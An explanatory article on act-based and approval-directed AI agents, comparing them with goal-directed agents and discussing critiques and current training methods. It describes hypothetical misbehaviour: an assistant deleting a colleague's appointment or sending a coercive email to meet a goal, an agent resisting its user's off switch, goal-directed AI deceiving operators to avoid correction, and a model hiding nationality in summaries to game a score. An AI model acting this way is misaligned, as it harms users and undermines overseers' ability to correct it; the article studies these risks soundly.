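# Act-based AI agents: judging single actions by human approval, and filtering what the agent observes

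## What it means to judge an AI's actions one at a time

An act-based agent is an AI system that chooses each action by predicting what a human would approve of, do or prefer for that one decision. A goal-directed agent instead chooses actions for the outcomes it expects from them. Paul Christiano, a computer scientist who works on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), set out the act-based idea in a series of posts that began in December 2014. He was looking for a way to build capable machines without anyone having to specify their goals correctly in advance.

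### One decision, made twice

Suppose an office software assistant has access to a company's email and calendars, and a manager has asked it to set up a budget meeting for Thursday at ten. Five of the six people on her list have accepted, but the sixth, Dana, has a medical appointment at that hour. The table gives three possible next steps for the assistant, with invented figures.

| Possible next step | Chance that all six have accepted by noon | Manager's predicted rating, from 0 to 1 |
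|---|---|---|
| Ask Dana whether she can move her appointment | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| Ask the manager what to do | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Delete Dana's appointment and accept on her behalf | 0.99 | 0.02 |

Suppose first that the programmers built a goal-directed agent and gave it the goal "all six people have accepted by noon". Only the middle column counts, so the assistant deletes Dana's appointment. The software worked correctly and found the best way to achieve its goal, but the goal leaves out most of what makes a meeting worth holding, including whether Dana attends.

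An act-based assistant works from the right-hand column and writes to Dana. The manager would rate that step highly, largely because she wants six people in the room. She also does not want her staff's medical appointments to disappear, and her single rating reflects both concerns.

Let *o* be the information the assistant has and *a* a possible action. The goal-directed agent picks the *a* that maximises E[*U*(outcome) | *o*, *a*], the expected value of the outcome according to a fixed measure *U*. The act-based agent, in the version that works with ratings, picks the *a* that maximises E[*R*(*o*, *a*)], where *R* is the rating the manager would give that action. Consequences still affect the act-based agent's choice, but only through the manager's ratings. If she expects one action to turn out better than another, she should rate it higher.

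A programmer could try to repair the goal-directed version with a rule against deleting other people's appointments. The assistant might then email Dana in the manager's name to tell her that attendance is compulsory, which scores perhaps 0.95. A second rule would block that, but the assistant would then choose the highest-scoring option still allowed. The act-based version needs no list of rules, but it depends heavily on having a model of the manager good enough to give both tricks a low rating.

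The two designs also treat the manager's instruction differently. Christiano made this point in an exchange on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles where he and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about these ideas. If a user tells an act-based system to paint all the cars pink, he wrote, the system takes the instruction as evidence about which individual steps the user would approve of. In judging each step, the user considers whether it helps get the cars painted, along with anything else that matters to them.

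An act-based assistant can also reject a plan that would work. A fourth option might be to reshuffle four unrelated meetings, which would free everyone on Wednesday. The manager would see only pointless disruption and rate it 0.3, so the assistant would pass it up. Christiano's example, in Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, is a chess program, which should play moves that are good, not just moves that look good to the person judging it. He openly accepted the drawback that an action goes ahead only if it looks good to both the agent and its judge, so the weaker judgment of the two limits what the agent can do.

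The contrast between the two agents is less sharp than two columns of figures make it look. Both pick the action with the highest score, and in *User:IssaRice/AI safety/Possibility of act-based agents*, IssaRice records the suspicion that an act-based agent is therefore a goal-directed agent whose goal is approval. IssaRice also raises a difficulty about how large a single action can be. Much of the case for the design rests on judging actions one at a time, yet Christiano sometimes treats something as large as "help me stay in control" as one action. An assistant that submits "arrange the meeting" for approval as a single action is close to pursuing an outcome, as a goal-directed agent does.

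Christiano saw this problem and did not claim to have solved it. His post on act-based agents, preserved on Arbital, describes a person with a stake in a chess move. That person can have preferences about the move itself (castling looks best), what follows from it (keeping the bishop), the result of the game, the respect a win would bring to a research team, and living a fulfilling life. Preferences can also be narrower, about the separate steps of thought that produce the move. A machine that acts on the preference about the move itself is act-based, while one that acts on the preference about a fulfilling life is plainly pursuing a distant outcome. Several things change between those two cases, and Christiano wrote that it was "not entirely clear what the key difference is". The office example is well towards the narrow end, where the two designs are easy to tell apart.

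### Observations, labels and rewards

In this field, an agent is any system that takes in information and picks actions. The observation is all the information the agent has when it picks an action. For the assistant, that means the email thread, the six calendars and any notes it stored yesterday. Christiano counts the agent's stored state as part of the observation, and the state it moves to next as part of the action. So when the assistant writes itself a note for tomorrow, a human can judge that note as part of the action.

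The overseer is the human who judges the agent's actions, either alone or with assistants, computers and plenty of time. A label is the overseer's answer for one observation, which may be a rating of a proposed action or a recommendation of what to do.

No overseer can label every plan an AI considers. *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, a 2026 post, points out that even one person on an ordinary day considers several plans a second, or millions a year, and that an AI doing a great deal of useful work would need far more evaluations. A learned model therefore has to stand in for the overseer most of the time, and it is usually trained by supervised learning. The manager might label two thousand past situations. A learning algorithm then adjusts a model until its outputs match her labels on those cases, and the assistant applies the model to the next situation, which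 has no label.

People easily confuse a rating with a reward, which is also a number that scores behaviour. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning based on rewards, an agent normally learns to collect as much reward as it can over a whole run of actions. It maximises *r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. Suppose the assistant could switch the manager to a new calendar program without asking. She would rate that at 0.1, but it would raise each of her next ten ratings from 0.7 to 0.9. If her ratings were used as rewards and γ were 1, switching would give a total of 0.1 + 9.0 = 9.1, while an ordinary step rated 0.7 would give 0.7 + 7.0 = 7.7, so a reinforcement learner would switch. An act-based agent behaves as though γ were 0, so it compares 0.1 with 0.7 and leaves the calendar alone. If the manager had foreseen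 the benefit, she would have rated the switch higher, and the benefit would have counted through her rating.

The last distinction is between training data, which are observations that may receive a label, and test data, which are observations on which the agent acts for real. Christiano uses "test data" for the data people actually care about, such as Thursday's real meeting with the real Dana. Elsewhere in machine learning, the phrase usually means examples that researchers hold back to grade a model.

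### Where the idea came from

Christiano published the first essay, on approval-directed agents, on 1 December 2014. It describes a human called Hugh and an agent called Arthur. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest estimate. This is a form of automation because Hugh does not actually have to consider each action. On 21 December Christiano published a short follow-up on where to find a clever enough overseer. One suggestion was to let Arthur help Hugh, so that the pair would judge better than Hugh could alone and Arthur would learn from the better judgements.

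The broader term "act-based" came later. Arbital's undated *Act based agents* gives a common name to proposals that Christiano had already discussed: learning what the user would approve of, what the user would say to do, or what the user would prefer in the short term. Christiano credits the name to Yudkowsky and adopts it provisionally, "unless I hear something better". The name is slightly misleading because an act-based agent may carry out hundreds of acts in a row, though each act is judged separately.

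Yudkowsky had co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), then the main organization raising the worry that Christiano hoped to sidestep. *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* (2014) argues that an AI much more capable than people could develop its own tools and strategies for controlling its surroundings, as humans have done. Most goals people might give it would conflict with human interests, because the resources people use would also help it achieve its goal, and because it would achieve less of that goal if its operators corrected it. It would therefore have an incentive to deceive them.

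This can go wrong even when the goal is neither malicious nor stupid. Taylor and colleagues (2016) consider a case like the deleted appointment, but with far more at stake, in which a system has the task of curing Parkinson's disease. Its users might well object to a plan that multiplied robotic laboratories and ran fast, efficient experiments but did great harm to the biosphere. They would like to add "without doing anything drastic", but the paper notes that simple attempts to put that clause into a formal objective tend to produce functions that turn out to reward behaviour nobody intended.

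Telling an AI to learn its user's values and then act on them does not obviously help. Christiano's *Abstract approval-direction*, on Arbital, discusses Yudkowsky's example of an agent that considers taking its user's brain apart to extract all the information in it. An agent whose goal is to know the user's values as exactly as possible has some reason to do this. An agent that judges the action only by whether the user would approve of it now needs very little understanding of people to reject it.

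Christiano's main argument for the design is that its errors should usually do less damage. In the 2014 essay, he argued that a slightly wrong goal produces a system "actively opposed" to its users, with a motive to hide the fault from them. A slightly wrong picture of what the overseer would approve of should usually produce a clumsy or unhelpful system whose mistakes people can notice and fix. The argument does not assume that the agent predicts people perfectly.

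The 2026 post rejects Christiano's methods for building act-based agents, a family of training schemes called iterated distillation and amplification, arguing that none of them would work very well. But it tries to preserve the underlying intuition that an AI might refrain from lying to its supervisors because they would not want it to lie. It also names two obstacles: the learned stand-in for the human may diverge from the real human, and an agent that defers to a human's judgement may be limited by what that human knows.

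### Two questions

Judging an AI's actions one at a time involves a tradeoff between safety and usefulness. Christiano concedes that these agents have only as much foresight as their users, and adds that in some sense this is why they are robust. In the office example, relying on the manager's judgement saved Dana's appointment but also meant losing the clever reshuffle. Whether the approach is safe depends on whether errors in predicting the overseer are mostly harmless, and on whether an agent that depends on someone's approval has any reason to influence that person instead of doing the task. Its usefulness depends on how much the overseer's judgement can improve with better tools, longer deliberation and help from other AI systems, since that judgement limits how good the agent's decisions can be.

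The other question is what the agent should do when it observes something unlike anything a human has judged. Suppose that people sent all the invitations in the manager's two thousand labelled cases. A year later, half of the invitations come from other companies' assistants, which negotiate in seconds and make offers that no human colleague would make. The model will still output a rating for each possible reply, but it is much less clear what that rating means.

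Arbital's *Synthesizing training data* explains the difficulty for a system that learns from labels in advance and then goes to work. Its implicit instruction is to do what the overseer would have done or approved of if the current situation had appeared in training. That instruction is sensible for a routine email. But a situation involving the negotiating assistants could hardly have appeared in training, because they did not exist when the manager was labelling. Christiano expected the most troublesome changes to come from the spread of machine learning systems, which alters the situations that later systems meet.

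Yudkowsky's reply in the exchange about the pink cars concerns the same gap. He warned that a simple system might appear to learn what people want perfectly because its test problems are of the same kind as its training problems. The critical assumption would then go untested until it was too late to correct a failure. Christiano agreed that the gap needed closing, and his post proposes a group of learning systems to close it. One is a censor that hides parts of an observation until what remains could have come from training. He called the scheme "not very good", but thought it good enough to suggest that the obstacle is a practical one rather than an impossibility result.

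## Approval, imitation and short-term preference

When an act-based agent meets an unfamiliar observation, its model has to predict something about the overseer, which in Christiano's proposals can be a rating, an action or a preference. Two agents with the same overseer and the same observation can act differently if their models predict different things.

### Three ways to choose an action

An approval-directed agent takes the action it expects the overseer to rate highest after thinking about it at length:

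*a* = argmax E[*R*(*o*, *a*)]

As in the office example, *o* is the observation and *R* is the rating. The expectation averages over the agent's uncertainty about what the overseer would say. In Christiano's plain-English version of the question, on Arbital, the overseer Hugh understands the situation and has a few hours to rate the action from 0 to 1.

An imitation learner predicts what the overseer would do, or would tell it to do, and does that. It draws its action from a predicted distribution:

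*a* ~ P(overseer chooses *a* | *o*)

If a manager would phone a late supplier 70% of the time and write to them otherwise, an agent trained to imitate her will phone about as often as she would, and the imitation formula doesn't measure whether phoning is a good idea.

A preference learner works backwards from what the overseer says and does to what she wants in the short term, and acts on that:

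*a* = argmax E[*S*(*o*, *a*) | *D*]

*D* is the record of her behaviour, and *S* is how well an action serves her short-term aims. Nobody can collect *S* directly as a label, so the learner has to infer it. Christiano calls such a system a narrow value learner. Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning* gives his examples. One system learns that its user wants an appointment on Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, and another learns that its user wants to fix a particular bug without creating new ones. A narrow value learner may correct errors the user would recognise as errors, but it does not swap her short-term goals for very different ones that might serve her long-term values better.

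Machine learning researchers use these terms loosely in practice. For example, they often class inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from someone's behaviour, as a kind of imitation learning, although by the definitions above it is closer to preference learning.

A block-stacking robot shows how the designs differ. In Arbital's *Against mimicry*, Christiano imagines a person who stacks the blocks in about three seconds and succeeds 95% of the time. In the other trials, the pile collapses after the second block. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can fail in almost exactly the way the person does.

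An imitation learner that matches the person as closely as possible should fail every time. If the robot fails with probability *p*, the chance that it and the person do the same thing in a given trial is 0.05*p*, which is largest when *p* = 1. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of the robot's behaviour from the person's, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, is also smallest when the robot always fails. It is then ln(1/0.05), or about 3, but it is infinite if the robot ever stacks slowly, because the person never does. Yet the person wants the robot to stack the blocks slowly. Christiano suggests falling back on maximising something, such as a rater's score, and an approval-directed agent would stack them slowly.

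A second option shows how the approval-directed agent differs from a preference learner. Suppose the robot can also press each block down as it stacks, which takes fourteen seconds instead of ten. (This option and its figures are invented.) After thinking over recordings of both methods, the person rates the ten-second stack 0.80 and the fourteen-second stack 0.70, because she dislikes waiting. In her own work, though, she regularly goes back to press loose blocks into place. A preference learner could infer from this that she cares more about a firm tower than about four seconds, and press the blocks down. The approval-directed agent would leave them unpressed, because she rates that method higher. It isn't obvious whether her ratings or her conduct are better evidence of what she wants.

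### How to rate a risky action

A natural way of rating actions can make an approval-directed agent reckless. In Christiano's example, Hugh's agent Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge. Arthur puts the chance of collapse at 1% and believes that Hugh knows for certain whether the bridge will hold. Suppose Hugh rates the best action 1 and every other action 0. The best action is to cross if the bridge will hold and to wait if it won't.

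| Hugh's method | Action | Rating if the bridge would hold (99%) | Rating if it would collapse (1%) | Expected rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best action gets 1, others get 0 | Cross | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
| | Wait | 0 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Ratings reflect the stakes | Cross | 1 | −1000 | −9.01 |
| | Wait | 0.9 | 1 | 0.901 |

Arthur crosses the bridge under the first method and waits under the second. Hugh would never drive onto a bridge he knew was about to collapse, but under the first method he rates a fatal mistake and a wasted afternoon as equally bad. Under the second, he gives a wrong crossing a very bad rating and too much caution a small penalty. Arbital states this principle without numbers, so the figures −1000 and 0.9 are illustrative.

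Hugh's ratings also determine how much risk Arthur will accept. At a 1% risk of collapse, Arthur waits if Hugh rates a wrong crossing below about −8.9. If Hugh rates it −1000, Arthur crosses only if the chance of collapse is below about 1 in 10,000.

This is harder than it looks. If Hugh has to fit the same ratings onto a scale from 0 to 1, a wrong crossing gets 0, a safe crossing gets 1 and needless waiting gets 0.9999. Few people could reliably mark the difference between 0.9999 and 1 on a slider, and a learned model's prediction error could easily be larger than that difference.

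Christiano's other remedy is for Hugh to judge the decision by what Arthur knew. Hugh then gives crossing a high rating only if Arthur knew the bridge was safe, so a gamble gets a low rating even when Hugh knows the bridge would have held. Christiano thought Hugh should probably use both remedies, and that both are easier if Hugh can see which possibilities Arthur was considering. Ratings should reflect how bad each possible mistake would be.

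Judging an action by what the agent knew also makes the overseer's job easier. In another of Christiano's examples, on Arbital, an AI chooses between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. The overseer only has to work out which box is more likely to contain the diamond, using at least the evidence and thinking time the AI had, rather than find out where it actually is.

An imitation learner has the same problem at the bridge, but there are no ratings to adjust. If Hugh crosses whenever he knows the bridge will hold, the learner predicts with probability 0.99 that he will cross, so it crosses 99% of the time, however terrible a collapse would be. In his Arbital post on mimicry, Christiano treats a human's extra information as a minor problem, because the learner can still predict the human's behaviour from its own sensor readings. But in this case, the learner drives onto the bridge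 because it predicts Hugh's behaviour accurately. One remedy would be for Hugh to demonstrate while seeing only what the agent will see.

### Preferences now and preferences on reflection

The person stacking blocks expressed one preference in her ratings and a different one in her actions. In later explanations of his position, Christiano appeals to a third standard, what she would want if she thought about it properly. Preferences on reflection are what a person would arrive at after a long time to think, perhaps with help from AI assistants, whereas preferences as elicited are what she would state if asked now. Both can be short-term, because both can be about what should happen next.

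AlphaZero, a chess and Go program from the AI company DeepMind, has a neural network that suggests promising moves immediately and a search procedure that explores how the game might continue after each one. If we describe the program as though it had preferences, its long-term preference is to win. The network's first suggestion corresponds to a short-term preference as elicited, and the move chosen after a very long search corresponds to a short-term preference on reflection. Both concern only the next move, but the long search takes the rest of the game into account.

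Short-term preferences can take the future into account. One participant in a discussion with Christiano worried that a machine serving short-term preferences would feed people junk food, since people enjoy the taste and avoid it only for long-term reasons. Christiano answered that he meant preferences about near-term events, and that people judge those events partly by their later consequences.

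He needs the reflective reading for some of the preferences he cares about most, such as a user's wish to stay in control of her AI systems. A user may be unable to tell whether she is in control, so her answer today is weak evidence of whether the machine is respecting that wish.

The reflective reading also carries a risk, which Wei Dai describes in *List of resolved confusions about IDA* (iterated distillation and amplification), a guide to Christiano's vocabulary. An act-based agent may resist correction even after learning that its user wants to be able to correct it, because it may be wrong about what she would want on reflection. Suppose she reaches for the off switch and the agent concludes that, after careful thought, she would prefer to leave it running. An agent that followed her elicited preference would let her switch it off, but this one might not. Christiano replied that an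 agent with well-calibrated beliefs and a decent understanding of people should be right on average when it resists. He added that designers might want to guarantee that people can correct the agent anyway.

Some of the confusion came from Christiano's own wording. His Arbital post on act-based agents used "narrow" and "short-term" for the same preferences, and readers began treating "narrow preferences" as a technical term. According to Dai, Christiano no longer uses the two words interchangeably. A commenter on the list understood that the term "narrow preferences" had been an accident and that "narrow" properly describes a style of value learning. Christiano apologised elsewhere for the confusion.

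According to *List of resolved confusions about IDA*, "act-based" once meant a simpler AI that tries to do the kind of thing a human would do. Most people now use it for a system that serves the short-term preferences a person would have on reflection. Dai says this no longer seems particularly act-based.

### Where "act-based" ends

The preferences in Christiano's chess example range from liking a particular move to wanting a fulfilling life. At some point in that range, an agent that serves the preference is no longer act-based.

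A useful test for act-based behaviour is whose forecast decides the move. A machine that acts on the player's judgment that "castling looks best" castles, relying on her forecast. If it acts on her wish to "keep the bishop", it has to forecast for itself which moves will do that, including moves she would never have considered. On this test, only the bottom rung of the ladder is act-based, because keeping a bishop is already a goal, though one so small that it leaves little room for surprising plans.

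Act-based and goal-directed agents are harder to tell apart when the human's ratings come from longer reflection. Suppose the player at first rates castling 0.8 and a queen sacrifice 0.2, but the sacrifice would win 70% of the time and castling 55%. An act-based agent that predicts her first ratings would castle, while a goal-directed agent would sacrifice the queen. If she could analyse the position for as long as she liked, and rated each move by its chance of winning, her ratings would approach 0.55 for castling and 0.70 for the sacrifice. An act-based agent that predicts those ratings would also sacrifice the queen.

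With perfect reflection, then, the bottom of the ladder and the rung marked "win the game" lead to the same move. Christiano accepted something close to this, saying that the distinction between short-term and long-term preferences matters little for an AI that estimates reflective preferences perfectly, and matters mostly for the ways an AI can fall short. The case for act-based agents therefore depends on how they behave when their predictions are wrong.

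Another participant in those discussions suspected that Christiano, probably without intending to, used the vague term "short-term preferences" to mean very narrow preferences when he argued that the design was safe and much broader ones when he argued that it could compete with other AI systems. The examples range from an appointment on Tuesday to gaining resources and influence that the user can later use for any purpose. Christiano replied that approval-direction, imitation and narrow value learning are training steps not meant to exceed the overseer's abilities, and that the AI people finally deploy would learn from a much more capable overseer. This explains why the examples differ in ambition, but if a machine makes its own long-range plans to gain influence for its user, it is hard to see what keeps it from being goal-directed.

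### Which current training methods are act-based

Companies train language models in several ways, and some come much closer to Christiano's proposals than others. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, put the reinforcement learning methods into one formula. Training maximises the expected value of

Σ γᵗ *R*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ), summed from *t* = 0 to *T* − 1

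where *s*ₜ is the situation at step *t*, *a*ₜ is the action, *R* is the reward and *T* is the number of steps. As before, γ sets how much later rewards count. A method is act-based if *R* expresses a judgement of the action itself and the action gets no credit for rewards that arrive later.

| Training method | Source of the score | Does an action get credit for later success? | Act-based? |
|---|---|---|---|
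| Human ratings of single replies | A learned model of human judgements | No | Yes, if the reply counts as one action |
| Automatic checks of single answers | An answer key or software tests | No | No, because the result sets the score |
| Human labels on reasoning steps | A judgement of each step | Only if training adds up scores across steps | Yes, if each step counts alone |
| Step labels estimated from final answers | The chance of reaching the right answer | Yes, through the label | No |
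| Agents rewarded for final outcomes | The result of the whole task | Yes | No |

Christiano (2016), in *How common is imitation?*, argued that imitation was already a dominant way of training machine learning systems, though few researchers called it imitation. Object recognition systems copied human labellers, and translation systems copied human translators. A language model that learns to predict the next word of human writing also learns by imitation, although it imitates many authors rather than one chosen overseer.

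Human ratings of single replies fit the approval-directed formula closely. When *T* = 1 and *R* is a model trained on people's judgements, the sum reduces to the predicted rating of one reply. Training on these ratings differs from Arthur in two ways. The ratings come from people who may spend minutes on a reply, whereas Christiano wanted the judgement an overseer would reach after thinking at length. Arthur also estimates the rating of each action before choosing, while reinforcement learning adjusts a model until it tends to produce replies that score well, so the model need not be predicting approval when it writes a reply.

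A method can have only one step without being act-based. Yang and colleagues also place much of the recent training in mathematics and code at *T* = 1, but in that training a program compares the answer with a known solution or runs tests on the code, and nobody judges whether the reply was a sensible thing to write.

Supervision of reasoning steps scores each step of a solution separately, but whether it is act-based depends on where the labels come from. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a process reward model, which judges whether the current step is correct, from a value model, which estimates the chance of eventually reaching the right answer. Many developers try to build a process reward model but train it on labels suited to a value model. They have a language model complete the solution several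 times from each step, and label the step by how often the completions end correctly. A wrong step can get a good label if the model later recovers from it.

Zhang and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, compared sources of training labels using ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first mistake in a solution. A model trained on about 264,000 human-labelled samples scored 56.5 on average, while one trained on 860,000 samples labelled through repeated completions scored 40.1. The human-labelled solutions came from a different dataset, so the labels may not account for the whole gap. In a cleaner comparison, a model trained on the same 860,000 solutions, with another language model judging each step, scored 46.5.

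The order reversed when the researchers used the models to pick the best of eight solutions, though the scores were very close: 65.9 for labels from completions, 65.3 for the language-model judge and 64.9 for human labels. Predicting success and judging a step are different skills, and a test scored on right answers can fail to show the difference.

Developers nevertheless have strong reasons to move away from human labels. *StepWiser* (2025) calls human annotation of every step generally infeasible for larger and harder datasets, and trains its own judge on step labels derived from verified final answers. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) adds that people may mark down valid reasoning that they cannot follow, which puts a "human ceiling" on the model. It recommends basing rewards on compilers and formal proof checkers instead. These reasons are good if the goal is a more capable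 system, but the change replaces human judgement of the step with a measure of its outcome.

Agents that work through many steps towards a rewarded outcome are goal-directed by the definition used here. A coding agent may search files, edit a program and run it dozens of times before a test suite returns a score. Training reinforces early steps that contributed to later success, whether or not a person would have approved of them. Yang and colleagues describe a broad shift in this direction, from people judging individual cases to systems that obtain their own rewards and generate their own tasks.

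*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) presents a method from Google DeepMind for training agents over several steps while still judging single actions. The method sets γ to zero and rewards each action with *r*ᴵ + *r*ᴬ, where *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward and *r*ᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The paper describes Christiano's 2014 proposal as having a similar conceptual target. Filan (2025), introducing an interview with co-author David Lindner, describes the method as optimising actions against a human's sense of whether they are generally good. The method is approval-directed if *r*ᴵ also comes from the overseer's judgement, or if the designers leave *r*ᴵ out.

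Farquhar and colleagues found that the source of the approval matters here too. In one experiment, a language model rewrote loan applications as summaries meant to omit the applicant's nationality, and a loan decision was based on each summary. The researchers had built the data so that knowing the nationality would improve the score. In one version, they calculated approval for the rewriting step by having a frozen model make the loan decision and scoring the result. The model being trained learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries. When approval came from a language model that rated the summary without seeing the outcome, nationality did not affect the decisions. The task is small and artificial, and a language model stood in for the overseer, but the experiment shows how a score that looks like approval of one step can lead a model to pursue an outcome again.

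The paper also gives a practical answer to IssaRice's question about how large a single action can be. A step ends when the agent receives a reward or a response from its environment, so a long reply with pages of reasoning counts as one step, and a chain of ten tool calls counts as ten. Designers should keep each step small enough to evaluate accurately. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, because it can reduce performance and they considered the risks from those systems limited.

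## Whether a rough model of human approval is enough

Christiano's case for act-based agents depends on the claim that moderate errors in the learned model of the overseer do little harm. His critics doubt that the model will learn the right thing and worry about what happens when an agent searches for actions that the model rates highly.

### The robustness argument

Christiano argued that an agent needs to know very little about people to avoid a disaster. Even a very vague model of a user predicts that she would not approve of, recommend or prefer an action that kills her, so all three kinds of act-based agent would reject it. In *Corrigibility*, Christiano (2017) made the same point about lying to people and about switching off a robot when its owner presses the off button. He thought it much easier to judge whether a plan misleads someone than to invent a plan that does.

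He then claimed that a model close to the right one still leads to acceptable behaviour. He pictured a huge crater of "good enough" behaviours around the right one, such as asking the user what to do. In the budget meeting example, a model that rates writing to Dana at 0.77 instead of 0.85, and asking the manager at 0.78 instead of 0.70, would make the assistant ask when it should have written, losing a few minutes. Deletion, whose true rating is 0.02, would come out on top only if at least one prediction were off by more than 0.41.

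Finally, the agent can correct its remaining errors by asking. Even with an imperfect model of the overseer, it can predict that she would like the model to improve, so it asks questions and accepts corrections. Christiano calls an agent corrigible if it helps people find and fix its mistakes and stay in control of it. A corrigible agent that designs a successor should try to make it serve the overseer better, because she would want that too. He compares this process to walking along the bottom of a ravine instead of along a balance beam. An agent that accepts correction only because it shares the overseer's long-term values is on the beam, since a slight difference in values could make the two adversaries.

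The first premise is hard to dispute when an action comes with a plain description such as "kill the user", but real decisions rarely do. An agent might be choosing between two chemical orders or two changes to a program, and the model has to identify that one of them is dangerous before it can predict that anyone would object. The last step is also weak, because the safeguard depends on the model's prediction of how the overseer feels about being asked, and that prediction can be wrong.

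Christiano granted that some small changes to a mind would throw it out of the ravine. He also wrote that his discussion mostly concerned situations like those in training, and he set aside whether the predictor would be reliable in other situations. For that problem he favoured adversarial training, in which people search for inputs that make a system fail and then train it on them. Most of the later criticism concerns the same problem.

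### Graceful failure and lock-in

In his essay on Arbital, Christiano illustrated graceful failure with an apathetic overseer, Hugh, who rates every proposal superficially. The agent, Arthur, then does sloppy work, but he does not set out to achieve a distorted version of Hugh's values. People soon notice, unless Hugh also approves of actions that conceal the problem. This example is favourable because apathy makes all the ratings a little worse. A fault that made a few dangerous actions look excellent would be harder to notice and more harmful.

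The other advantage Christiano claimed is that the designers commit themselves to very little. A goal-directed AI might never correct mistakes in its goal, its prior beliefs, its way of handling infinite quantities, or its decision theory (its rule for turning beliefs and goals into choices), so its designers have to get these right at the start. An approval-directed agent that meets an unforeseen situation does what the overseer would most approve of, so its designers don't have to decide in advance how it should respond. It can also change its own reasoning procedure, or even take on a different overseer, if the current overseer approves.

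However, the agent repairs itself only when its model predicts that the overseer would rate the repair highly, so if the model is badly wrong about repairs, the fault can persist. People can still add correct labels, which should be easier than changing the goal of a machine that resists, but someone has to notice the fault first.

### A wrong theory that fits the data

Yudkowsky considered this argument too optimistic, according to a comment by Christiano on his own post. A system that learns to predict people might learn the general rule that humans take and approve of actions that maximise expected utility, under a notion of utility it has also learned. If that notion differs from what people value, the system could predict approval for an action that kills its users, because that action scores highest on the utility it learned.

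Suppose all two thousand of the manager's labelled cases fit the rule "she approves of whatever gets everyone to accept soonest". A learner that adopts the rule will predict her ratings well on routine days. On the day of Dana's appointment, it will predict a rating of about 0.99 for deletion, when the true rating is 0.02. The error of 0.97 far exceeds the margin of 0.41, and more routine cases would not reduce it. IssaRice quotes a remark that anything able to predict a person may do so by modelling them as an approximately rational planner, which makes such a rule more plausible.

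Christiano was "not impressed", replying that a prediction that people would endorse their own deaths is objectively bad, so everything depends on how hard it is for the system to notice that the prediction is bad, or at least uncertain. He said it looks comically bad to a human, and he doubted that this was only because humans are good at predicting other humans. In *Corrigibility*, he added that failures to predict the overseer should become rarer as agents become more capable, and that people would see plenty of evidence about this long before the stakes were high.

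Yudkowsky did not think early evidence would settle the question. He warned that a system might look corrigible while it was less capable than people, then behave in extreme ways when it became more intelligent and reconsidered the same simple principle. Christiano disagreed about how the principle would work. He expected it to shape the agent's reasoning throughout, so the agent would have no explicit rule to reinterpret.

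Researchers could test part of this disagreement by training approval models of increasing size on routine decisions, then evaluating them on plans that people rate differently than a simple rule would predict. Christiano's view implies that larger models should make fewer bad mistakes, or at least be uncertain when they make them. If larger models more often gave confident high ratings to appalling plans, that would be strong evidence for Yudkowsky's view.

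Such tests cover only situations that researchers can create in advance. Jeremy Gillen bases his objection on this limit in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025). He compares AI developers to a shipbuilder who can test only on a lake but has to promise that the ship will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. Lake tests quickly expose leaks and drag, but they can't produce the forces of a storm, so the builder has to estimate those from theory. The storm stands for the situation after an AI has helped run ten large research projects and improved its own design along the way.

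Gillen includes act-based agents in this criticism. An agent's model of its overseer might stay crude while the agent grows more capable, until the imagined overseer can no longer judge complicated situations. Or the agent might consult the imagined overseer only when she seems to know more than it does, and eventually stop consulting her. Early tests could miss either flaw. He also doubts Christiano's remedy, since an advanced system may recognise a test, and training on each failure may remove the symptom but not its cause. He considers the approach "near guaranteed to fail". He bases that estimate on his own attempts to imagine flaws that would survive testing, and admits that this method could exaggerate the risk. The ship comparison is a good reason not to rely on tests alone, but it doesn't show how likely failure is.

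Human behaviour offers some support for Christiano's view. *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* describes a man who admires an honest friend and judges his own plans by imagining the friend's reaction. He may refuse to lie even when he is confident he would get away with it. People can evidently guide themselves by a learned approximation of someone else's approval. But a commenter on the post pointed out that if imagined approval departs from what is good, no feedback loop corrects it.

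### Searching for the highest rating

Ryan Carey, who commented on the same Christiano post as Yudkowsky, wrote that if an agent draws its actions from a known distribution of human behaviour, an action close to a good one may well be good too. But an agent that searches for the best-scoring action can still choose something extreme that its designers never considered.

Part of the problem is statistical. Suppose an agent considers 1,000 actions that all deserve a rating of 0.60, and its predictions have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest prediction will be too high by about 3.2 standard deviations on average, so if the agent picks that action, it expects a rating of about 0.76 and gets 0.60. The average overestimate would be about 1.5 standard deviations with ten actions and about 4.9 with a million.

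In this case the agent overestimates the action it chooses but loses nothing by choosing it, because all the actions are equally good. Such mistakes do harm when the model is least accurate about the worst actions, which is likely if people have labelled few examples of them. Suppose ten of the 1,000 actions are unfamiliar and harmful. They deserve a rating of 0.10, and the model's errors in rating them have a standard deviation of 0.30. An agent choosing at random would pick one of the ten 1% of the time, but an agent choosing the highest predicted rating would pick one about 13% of the time. If 100 of the 1,000 actions were unfamiliar and harmful in this way, the agent choosing the highest predicted rating would pick one of them about 75% of the time.

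Christiano saw a version of this problem in his original essay on Arbital. He wrote that Hugh might rate some actions highly because he does not understand them, and that an agent maximising Hugh's approval might find and take those actions. His remedy was to make the agent's internal reasoning approval-directed as well. Carey's comment mentions a different remedy, limiting how hard the agent searches.

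### Sampling from the better human actions

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed an agent that samples from good actions instead of choosing the best one. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains the method, called quantilizing. The designer starts with a probability distribution γ over actions, such as the probability that a person would take each one. The agent ranks the actions by a score, keeps the top fraction *q* of the distribution, and samples from that fraction in proportion to γ. A 0.1-quantilizer samples from the top tenth. In an act-based agent, the score could be the predicted rating.

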